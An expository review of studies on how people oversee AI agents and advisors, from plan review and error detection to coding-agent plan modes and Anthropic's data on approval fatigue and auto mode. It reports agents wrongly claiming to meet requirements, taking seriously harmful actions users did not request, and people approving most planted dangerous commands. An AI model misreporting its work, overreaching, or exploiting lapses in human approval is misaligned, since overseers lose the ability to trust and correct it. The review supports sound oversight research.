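The researchers did not measure whether participants caught more errors. A driver who hears that the assistant has found Lukas Bergheim may realise that it has the wrong Mr Bergheim, but this helps only if the driver can interrupt before the assistant does something that matters. Similarly, if the agent announced that it was deleting the old records while it was already doing so, the clinic's receptionist might be too late to stop it.

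In interviews, participants wanted detailed reports at first, fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, and more detail again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. Adjusting the detail this way would probably make the assistant more pleasant to use, but the assistant would have to detect which requests were ambiguous. If it picks the wrong contact with high confidence, it may not give the extra detail.

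### Finding errors in finished work

A person may also look at an agent's work only after the agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of how well people find errors in the records of Microsoft's agent Magentic-UI. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

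In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to "just trust it". A detection rate counts such people as successes, even though they failed to fix the problem or decided to ignore it.

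The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to evidence, and a "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to how hard the questions were.

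People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one explained that they could have followed a similar process themselves. The pilots who looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country had made a similar judgement. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still read the wrong figure at one of them.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with links to the full record. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.

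| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 per cent to 77 per cent with the new display, but only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They detected 54 per cent of errors with both displays. Those who found an error were about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the study was so small that this could be chance. The evidence that confidence rose among those who missed an error is slightly stronger, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

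The green ticks in the new display may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In the clinic, a tick beside "all dates converted" would be equally reassuring whether the conversion was right or wrong. The manager would learn more by comparing a few appointments with the old program, because that check would not rely on the agent's account.

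### Why the results differ

Editing damaged good plans in the study by He and colleagues, but no such harm appeared in the Waypoint experiment. The way people made changes probably explains part of the difference. He and colleagues had members of the public rewrite plans in a strict format for a weak model. The developers using Waypoint left 56 comments and edited the text directly only twice, so the agent did nearly all the rewriting. Newer models may also recover better from clumsy instructions. But the tests in the Waypoint experiment were so easy that they could have missed some damage. Until someone compares the two methods directly, it seems safer for people to describe what is wrong and for the agent to revise the plan and show them what changed.

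Confidence also moved in opposite directions in the two experiments. Taking part in planning reduced it in the first, while Waypoint increased it in the second. He and colleagues compared people who could change a plan with people who could not, and having to look for problems may well create doubt, whereas Felder and colleagues asked everyone to look for problems and compared two tools for doing so. Neither change in confidence came with a clear improvement in judgement. Trust was no better calibrated in the first experiment, and quiz scores were no better in the second.

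The results on repeated approval also seem to conflict. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to approve every action blocked the most overreach, while the developer who kept pressing "Enter" had stopped discussing plans. The difference in time probably matters. Yan's participants made 18 decisions in a little over two minutes, and seven of the actions were overreach. A developer may answer such requests every day for months and find that nearly all of them are harmless. Yan's result is good evidence that people can stop some unwanted actions in a short session by approving each action, but not that they would still do so after a thousand requests.

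Detection rates vary widely too. Zhou and colleagues' participants overlooked an error in 5 of 40 trials, while those who saw finished work from GPT-5 missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The first group had nothing to do but watch the agents, while the second had to reconstruct what had happened from a long record. The errors also differed, and a missing item in a shopping basket is easier to see than an unsuitable source for a price.

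Better models will make many of the mistakes in these experiments less common, but it is harder to predict whether people will notice those that remain. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants missed roughly half of the wrong answers from both GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o, though on different questions. If errors become rarer but no easier to see, people will have less practice finding them and less reason to expect them. An organisation could monitor this by occasionally planting a harmless error and recording whether the reviewer catches it.

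## Experiments in which people carry out the advice themselves

Participants in the experiments with AI agents mostly judged plans or work that a machine had produced. When an AI gives advice, the person also does the work, so researchers can compare how good a plan looked with how well it worked. They can also take the help away and test what people have learned.

### Plans that look helpful and plans that help

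*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison with 126 people from university courses and online forums. The participants answered 300 questions. Half were school maths problems, and half were trivia questions, such as where the first tsar was born, that required several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question, averaging about three steps. The plans described what to work out but didn't include any of the answers.

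Two-thirds of the participants first saw both plans in full and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately. Whatever they picked, the software gave them one of the two at random and revealed it one step at a time. They had three minutes per question, with a calculator for maths and a search tool for trivia. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of a plan.

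Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would have known the answer the second time. Balepur and colleagues therefore used a model from educational testing that separates a person's skill from the difficulty of the task:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of answering the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between θ and β. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The model also accounted for how long correct answers took. For each question, the plan with the lower β counted as more helpful.

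| Method of choosing between two plans | Picked the more helpful plan, maths | Picked the more helpful plan, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help people more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent that carried out the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

With 150 pairs of plans in each subject, the majority's choices are hard to distinguish from coin tosses. People were usually about as fast and accurate with a plan they had rejected as with one they had picked, so differences in taste don't explain the result.

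One reason may be that the two plans in many pairs were about equally helpful. People used each plan only eight or nine times on average, so chance partly decided which one counted as more helpful, and so even a perfect judge would have scored below 100 per cent. But some differences were large. In a problem about a basketball player's scoring, most people preferred a plan that began with her total points over the season. That plan led to the right answer 30 per cent of the time, while a plan that worked out her points per game always did.

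Balepur and colleagues examined all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some flaws appeared only when people acted on the plan. For one trivia question, people preferred the plan that used a single search to find a country, but the search tool led to an irrelevant page. The rejected plan split the search in two and worked every time.

People also preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. In maths, brevity did not predict which plan helped. In trivia, shorter plans helped somewhat, but all the features the researchers measured, including length and readability, explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. These features explained only 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in preferences, so people were also responding to something else.

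The researchers then looked at 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, half of them from an AI agent. Most failed because people carried out a correct step badly. One plan told people to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and someone counted six letters instead of seven. The software prompted people to type in the result of each step, but it moved on without correcting them, a weakness similar to that of Suchman's copier. An advisor that checked the intermediate result could have caught the mistake.

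Everyone followed the plans one step at a time, so the experiment does not show whether a complete plan would have worked better. It suggests that reading a plan is a poor way to predict how well it will work, even when the plan has only three steps.

### What preferences teach a model

Developers often train language models on comparisons like these. People choose between two answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose plans for qualities that do not help, the training will encourage those qualities.

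Balepur and colleagues tested six existing reward models. In trivia, each matched people's preferences 60 to 66 per cent of the time but picked the more helpful plan only 51 to 53 per cent of the time. The pattern was much weaker in maths, where two reward models matched preferences better than helpfulness, two did the reverse, and two matched both equally well.

The researchers did not train a language model on the preferences, so they do not know how much worse its plans would become. Rewarding only correct plans would not solve the problem, because most of the failures they studied involved correct steps. They recommend using feedback from people who have carried out a plan.

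These experiments are expensive. The study cost $4,000 even though its tasks took three minutes at most, and the result of a longer task, such as moving a clinic's records, may not be clear for weeks. An advisor that gives one step at a time and asks how it went could collect some of this feedback in ordinary use, whereas someone who receives a complete plan may rate it before starting. Reports on single steps can still mislead. The clinic's receptionist would truthfully report that the import had finished without an error, even if problems with the records appeared later.

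### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Completing a task is different from understanding it, and research on computer tutors offers the largest body of evidence on how step-by-step help affects learning. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist, reviewed this research in 2011. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) presents the results as effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts each effect size into the rank an average tutored student would have among untutored students, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

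| Kind of tutoring, compared with none | Number of results | Average effect | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and hints on the final answer | 165 | 0.31 | 62 |
| Feedback and hints on each step | 28 | 0.76 | 78 |
| Discussion of the reasoning behind each step | 26 | 0.40 | 66 |
| A human tutor | 10 | 0.79 | 79 |

Help on each step appears more than twice as effective as help on answers, but this compares averages from different experiments. Only two results compared them directly. These favoured help on steps by an average of 0.40, but only one was statistically reliable.

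A plausible reason for the advantage is that feedback on a step narrows the search for a mistake to that step. A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong has to search the whole solution, much like a person diagnosing an agent's error after a long run.

Dividing the help more finely did not clearly add anything. In direct comparisons, discussing the reasoning had an average advantage of 0.16 over help on steps, but none of the 11 results was reliable. VanLehn suggests that the benefit of more frequent interaction levels off once students get help on each step.

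*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a later review of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching. The gain was much larger on locally written tests than on standardised ones, so students may have learned mainly what the tutoring covered.

Unlike most AI advisors, these tutors respond to the student's own attempt at each step. Their designers also have to work out the acceptable steps in advance, so the software contains something like a complete plan that the student doesn't see. An advisor that tells the receptionist which button to press next also guides her step by step, but she doesn't have to work out any of the steps herself.

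### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this difference with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey.

About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers on very similar problems. The researchers assigned each class to one of three arrangements for the practice period:

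- Some classes had only their textbooks and notes.
- Some could also use *GPT Base*, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that usually gave the solution if a student asked for it.
- Some could use *GPT Tutor*, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. It also had the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The scores below are out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

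| | Books and notes only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores almost unchanged.

The practice scores do not isolate the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor had the solutions while GPT Base gave a correct answer only 51 per cent of the time. The exam scores are more informative. There was no clear sign that students did especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base got wrong, as they should have if its faulty reasoning had misled them. It seems more likely that they copied solutions without working through them, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" Current models would make far fewer mistakes on such problems,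 but that alone would not give students a reason to do the work themselves.

Hints prevented the harm but did not produce better exam results than books and notes, even though students sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13 per cent more time with it. Four sessions may have been too few to produce gains like those in VanLehn's review.

Students who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A developer who relied on students' ratings would have missed the harm, just as one who relied on preferences would have failed to identify the more helpful plans in the study by Balepur and colleagues.

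### Maps and turn-by-turn directions

In a navigation experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, 66 people walked to six places in a city, along routes of about 145 to 300 metres with three turns each. Twenty-two used GPS on a mobile phone, 23 used a paper map, and the other 21 first walked each route with a researcher. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that the phone users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and drew poorer sketches of the routes afterwards. The people who had first walked the routes with a researcher did best.

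Ishikawa and colleagues thought that the result might be partly due to walkers' unfamiliarity with the technology, which would matter less today. They also noted that the small screen could not always show the walker and the destination together, and that people looked at the phone instead of their surroundings. The screen could therefore leave walkers without an overview, as step-by-step guidance often does.

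Aslan, Schwalm and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Spatial Knowledge in Location Aware Mobile Pedestrian Navigation Systems*, tested junction-by-junction directions more directly. Forty-eight people walked through a zoo with a handheld computer that told them where to go at each of 16 junctions. Afterwards they remembered the correct direction at 78 per cent of the junctions. Another 16 people used paper maps, each covering a quarter of the route. They studied each map, drew the directions on it, handed it back and walked that part from memory before receiving the next one. They remembered the directions almost perfectly and placed the junctions more accurately on a plan of the zoo than the first group did. But they took part in a separate, later study, and drawing the route may have helped them as much as the map did.

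Incremental directions can still leave decisions to the walker. In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) had 53 people look for five places on Microsoft's campus without seeing a map. Some heard spoken turn-by-turn directions. Others had to choose their own path to each place, guided by a continuous sound that seemed to come from its direction.

Among the 24 newcomers, those who followed the sound later pointed to the five places with an average error of 17 degrees, compared with 37 degrees for those who followed directions. On a map, the sound group misplaced them by an average of 86 metres and the directions group by 178. The two groups walked about the same distance. People who already knew the campus pointed about equally well with either kind of help.

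Maths hints and turn-by-turn directions both arrive a piece at a time, but hints leave the person something to work out. Having something to work out seems to matter more for learning than whether the advice comes in pieces. A complete route can also make people passive. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, people whose device displayed the route to the goal simply followed it, and they recognised fewer scenes afterwards than people who used a paper map with no route marked.

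Advice that teaches people more can also make them do the task less well. *Navigation assistance* compared several displays and found that those showing the route helped people follow it accurately but taught them less about the layout of the area, while comprehensive displays had the opposite effect. Someone who needs to reach a hospital quickly should get the directions. In the clinic, the staff will probably move their records only once, so the receptionist has little reason to master the process. But she will book appointments in the new program every day, so it makes sense to let her try each step of booking before the advisor helps.

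### The same instructions in different portions

None of these experiments compared giving people the same instructions all at once with giving them one step at a time. Few experiments seem to have made this comparison, and recent ones on AI advice for repairs, cooking, assembly or medical self-care seem especially rare. The closest evidence comes from older research on written instructions.

The psychologists Duggan and Payne had some people learn a procedure by reading three or four steps before carrying them out, and others by reading and carrying out one step at a time. In two experiments, people who had to read several steps at a time later performed the procedure better without the instructions. They had to hold the steps in memory, as did the zoo visitors who studied about four junctions at a time. An advisor could group steps this way to help the person manage alone next time. Single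 steps may be safer if a mistake would be serious and the person will never repeat the task, though these experiments do not establish that.

Seeing the goal can also help with short tasks. In *Folding a fish, making a mushroom*, Novick and Morse (2000) gave 180 students written instructions for folding paper objects. Some also got a picture of the finished object, and others got that picture plus one for each step. For objects that needed few steps, the final picture was about as useful as the full set. For longer tasks, the final picture was no better than text alone. People following a long procedure evidently need more than a clear idea of the result.

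### When people need the complete plan

A person often cannot judge the first step without knowing what comes after it, and some of the pilots who built routes leg by leg had this problem too. An AI system might tell the receptionist to export the appointments as a simple table, which is reasonable unless the clinic later needs the doctors' notes attached.

The receptionist can check a complete plan against facts she already knows, such as whether the practice manager is away on the day of the deletion, without foreseeing every fault in the plan. People in Balepur and colleagues' study had a different task. They had to predict how well each of two complete plans would work, and they could not reliably pick the better one. Those results do not necessarily weaken this argument.

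People may also have to commit money or time before they start. Someone who wants to retile a shower needs to know the total cost, how many tiles to buy and how long the shower will be out of use. If the advisor mentions a waterproof layer only after the old tiles are off, the household may go a weekend without a shower while someone finds the materials. The advisor should give the expected cost and waiting times at the start.

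People may also lose contact with the advisor. Aslan and colleagues point out that people rely on what they know of an area when a navigation device breaks or its battery runs out. A patient changing a dressing at home could be worse off if the connection drops after they remove the old dressing. A saved copy of all the instructions would let the patient finish, and it should include the signs that they need to stop and call a nurse.

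Finally, experienced people may find waiting for each step a burden. VanLehn notes that some learners neither need nor like step-by-step help. An advisor could let users read ahead, but they may not use the option. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, about a third of the participants could switch to the other plan while they worked on a question, but they often didn't use that feature.

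## Coding agents in tests and in daily use

Software developers who work with AI agents leave a fuller record than people who follow written instructions or directions. The coding tool can store the plan and every command, code change, approval, and interruption, and automated tests can check much of the finished work. This makes coding the best place to study what happens to a plan after a person approves it.

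### How a plan mode works

A *plan mode* stops a coding agent from changing a project until a person has approved its plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how this works in Claude Code. The agent reads files and runs commands to explore the code, then writes a plan, presents it and waits. The developer has three main choices:

- Approve the plan and let the agent work in *auto mode*, where a second model checks actions before they run and blocks those it judges too risky.
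- Approve the plan but review each edit separately.
- Keep planning, and tell the agent what to change.

The developer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The software normally blocks edits to the project until the developer approves, but not when the developer has enabled an option to skip all permission checks.

Other tools enforce the waiting period by limiting what the agent can do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a separate planning agent whose tools can read and search the code but not change it. In an earlier design, the main agent had to switch in and out of a planning mode, and when it sometimes failed to switch back, a person had to step in. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar limit for databases, where the planning agent can run queries that read data but not ones that change it.

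Some teams save these plans alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the plans most often cover the steps to carry out, the files involved and how to test the result. None of the plans it examined clarified what the software should do or explored different designs, and the study does not show whether saved plans lead to better work. Developers also struggle to spot flawed assumptions in plans that appear as ordinary chat text, which is why Felder and colleagues built Waypoint.

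### Whether agents keep to a plan

Approving a plan gives a developer little control if the agent then does something else. The plan is usually just text in the model's instructions, and nothing forces the model to follow it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent to measure how closely it followed its plan and whether doing so helped.

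The agent had to fix real problems that users had reported in open-source software. Its standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The researchers ran the agent with four language models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Each model attempted 528 problems ten times, once under each of eight plan settings and twice more with the standard plan. The researchers used the two repeats to measure how much the results varied by chance.

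Liu and colleagues score adherence by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root:

adherence = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out at all. Order is the largest share of phases that it begins in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that were not in the plan. An agent that writes its test before exploring the code, but otherwise follows the plan, gets 1, 0.75 and 1 on these measures, for an overall score of 0.91. One that explores the code, changes it and submits the result without any tests gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63.

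The table summarises how the plan affected the number of problems the agent solved on the main set of 497.

| Plan setting | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer than with the standard plan for all four models; a small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a large one for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Standard plan without the reproducing test | A marked drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, and a drop for both DeepSeek models |
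| Standard plan without the final check | A large drop for GPT-5 mini, a slight one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | A small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Written summary added at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Code change moved before the reproducing test | DeepSeek-V3 rose from 191 to 196; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell moderately |
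| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More than with a single statement of the plan, for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan, here a sensible one with a phase missing, does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproducing tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase, as if the omission were an instruction. An agent moving the clinic's records might compare the old and new versions unprompted, but skip the comparison if its plan went straight from the import to the deletion. A person approving that plan could easily miss the flaw because every line would be correct.

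The DeepSeek-R1 results support the conclusion less strongly. The model wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 runs when the plan lacked the reproducing test, but also in 413 runs when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end. It seems to have been sensitive to almost any change in its instructions, whether or not the change made the plan worse.

Even the standard plan sometimes hindered the models. For each model, there were 4 to 16 problems that it consistently solved without a plan but did not solve with one. In these cases, the model followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. The researchers also suspect that the models had seen some of the solutions during training.

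Reminders helped all four models solve more problems, but they clearly improved adherence only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, reminders may have helped by bringing the agent back from a side issue to the original problem, without changing which phases it went through.

Adherence to the plan is also a poor measure of quality on its own. Successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy problems and follow the full plan on hard ones, so its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones. Rewarding agents for strict adherence could make them do unnecessary work on easy tasks.

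These results concern a general routine that developers wrote in advance, not a detailed plan that the agent drafted for one task and a person approved. A specific plan might be easier to follow, or it might contain more mistakes. Adherence was 13 per cent lower on average on a set of 31 harder problems, which suggests that agents depart from plans more often on difficult work. None of the four models is among the strongest now available, and newer ones may follow instructions better.

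### When a request arrives in pieces

Liu and colleagues gave the agent the whole problem at the start. Models can do much worse when they receive the same information over several messages, as Laban and colleagues showed in 2025, partly with school maths problems. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) explains that Laban's team split each problem into parts and revealed one part at a time. All 15 models tested did substantially worse than when they received the problem in one message. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports an average drop of 39 per cent across six kinds of task.

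The main reason seems to be that models guess at missing information and attempt a final answer too soon. They then rely on that answer when the remaining details arrive. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that performance partly recovered when the experimenters removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation.

The problem persisted in 2026, though not in every model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Most were less accurate and less reliable when a question came in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code for 542 tasks and revised it over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 per cent of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns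 rarely restored it. For five of the six models, the largest losses came at the second or third turn. Some of these models were small or old, so the results do not show how the strongest current models would do.

Explanations for the drop differ. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models take them to mean, and argues that larger models will not close that gap. It proposes using a second model to turn an ambiguous conversation into explicit instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* similarly found that combining the scattered details into one request could eliminate the drop for some of the systems.

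This applies to how the user states the request, not how the agent divides the work, so it isn't an argument against step-by-step guidance. A receptionist can tell the AI system at the start that the clinic needs the doctors' notes and will delete the old records, and still ask for one step at a time. The risk is greater if she mentions the notes only after the export, because the system may then patch its earlier instructions when it should reconsider them. Restating the full request after an important change also helps, as does repeating earlier checks in case the change has broken something that used to work.

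Zhao's finding that a model did better on chains of arithmetic when given a shorter list of numbers is compatible with this, because the shorter list still contained everything the model needed for those steps.

### Developers working on real issues

Tests of models leave out the person who decides how to divide the work. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues (unresolved bugs or feature requests) in projects they had worked on before. The developers used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. They abandoned four issues for outside reasons, such as doubts about whether the reported problem was real, and resolved 16 of the other 29 to their own satisfaction.

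Some developers gave the agent the entire issue and asked for a solution, which Kumar and colleagues call the *one-shot* strategy. Others worked incrementally, dividing the issue into parts and asking for the next part only when they were satisfied with the last. The one-shot strategy succeeded on 38 per cent of issues and the incremental strategy on 83 per cent. Working incrementally took more effort, an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with 7.

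The developers chose their own strategies, so the incremental group may have had easier issues. But one developer said they trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it more closely on those involving several parts of the code. If others did the same, the incremental group had the harder issues, and the comparison understates the benefit of working in parts. The kind of issue also mattered, since developers resolved all five issues that involved only user interface changes but just 5 of 13 other bugs. If the one-shot group had more of those other bugs, the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

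Differences in developers' knowledge are probably a more serious problem for the comparison than differences in the difficulty of the issues. Someone who can divide an issue into sensible parts already understands much of it. Developers who worked incrementally drew on their knowledge of the project in 64 per cent of their requests for code, compared with 47 per cent in the one-shot group, and they more often read the existing code themselves. Across both strategies, developers succeeded on 14 of 22 issues when they gave the agent such knowledge and on 2 of 7 when they did not. A fair test would randomly assign the strategies to people who knew the code equally well.

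The comparison also covers only 29 issues, so a few different outcomes could have narrowed the gap considerably. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and advise against generalising from such small numbers.

The developers' behaviour suggests why dividing the work into smaller pieces might help. They stopped the agent early in 39 per cent of responses in which it took more than three actions, but in only 9 per cent of those with three or fewer. One developer was uncomfortable because the agent made edits that were hard to track. However, current agents would probably solve many of the issues that this one could not, so there is less to gain from dividing the work.

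In 2026, developers also seem to let coding agents do some of the work of dividing up tasks. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 171 people who used coding agents. When asked who should split work into pieces that a person can review, 43 per cent answered mainly or only the agent, 30 per cent both equally, and 27 per cent mainly or only the human. The four early users whose 2025 blog posts the researchers had studied first split the work themselves. In the survey, 86 per cent still left the decision on whether a change is ready to release mainly or entirely to the human. The respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and LinkedIn groups, and many worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what developers in general think.

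*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 developers worked on unfamiliar code. It compared a GitHub Copilot assistant that answered questions in the code editor with a Copilot agent that did the work. The agent reduced average completion time by 61.7 per cent and self-reported workload by 57.4 per cent, but the code was not significantly more correct. With the agent, developers moved from taking an active part to passively supervising, which Appelt and Glauben fear could lead to overreliance and a loss of skill.

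The study compares the advisory and agentic settings, not complete plans and step-by-step guidance. Getting code of similar quality in less than half the time is a considerable benefit. But a study this small could miss a moderate change in correctness in either direction, and developers who mostly watched may have learned less about code they would later have to maintain.

### How people supervise agents in daily use

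Usage records cover far more people than any of these experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used the tool fewer than 50 times let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

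Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but they compare groups with different amounts of experience. People who disliked the tool may have quit before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have tried harder tasks.

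An interruption may come too late to prevent an irreversible step, but such steps seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, which suggests that a few well-placed checkpoints could cover most of them. A model made these estimates from the context of each action, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

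The agent can also create a checkpoint by asking a question. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions).

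In newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. The approval rate that Felder and colleagues cite for HULA implies that engineers rejected about 18 per cent of its plans.

The two rejection rates for plans are hard to compare because the products have different users and tasks. "Rejecting" a plan may also mean asking for a revision. If a developer sends a plan back twice and then approves it, two of the three decisions count as rejections even though the plan goes ahead. Comparing plans with single actions within Claude Code is more useful. It suggests people engage more with a plan, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

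### A test of repeated approvals

Anthropic also tested whether people approve dangerous commands. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. At some point in each session, the approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The researchers compared the testers' decisions with those of the automatic check used in auto mode. The table shows all four combinations, calculated from the published totals.

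| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more than the automatic check alone. People refused about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

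People blocked about 60 per cent of unwanted actions in Yan's experiment, but it was too short to show whether they would keep doing so after many more requests. Anthropic's result suggests that most would not. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. Yan's unwanted actions were frequent and described in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one technical command among many harmless ones. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. But in ordinary use, people may have much longer to become inattentive. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

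The company published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The commands also looked dangerous in themselves. When a command is generally harmless but wrong in a particular case, a person may have information that the automatic check lacks. For example, the clinic's manager might know that a patient is suing over a missed appointment and that the old records are evidence.

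Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions manually.

With auto mode as the default, approving the plan may be the only decision a developer makes before the agent starts changing code. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to *Choose a permission mode*. This saves time on routine work, but it discourages the questions that Anthropic's earlier study identified as an important form of oversight. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

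### What an approval in a log can mean

A log can record that someone pressed "approve" and how long they took, but not whether they considered the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who are asked repeatedly for approval start giving it without much thought. This could explain the 97 per cent approval rate for single actions, but so could an agent that rarely proposes anything harmful.

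People may also check work in ways the log does not record, like the developer who skimmed a plan but read the finished code line by line. Anthropic acknowledges that a human may later review the work of an agent that appears to act alone. When the company checked its own classifications, it found that the model sometimes made the opposite error and identified human involvement where there was none.

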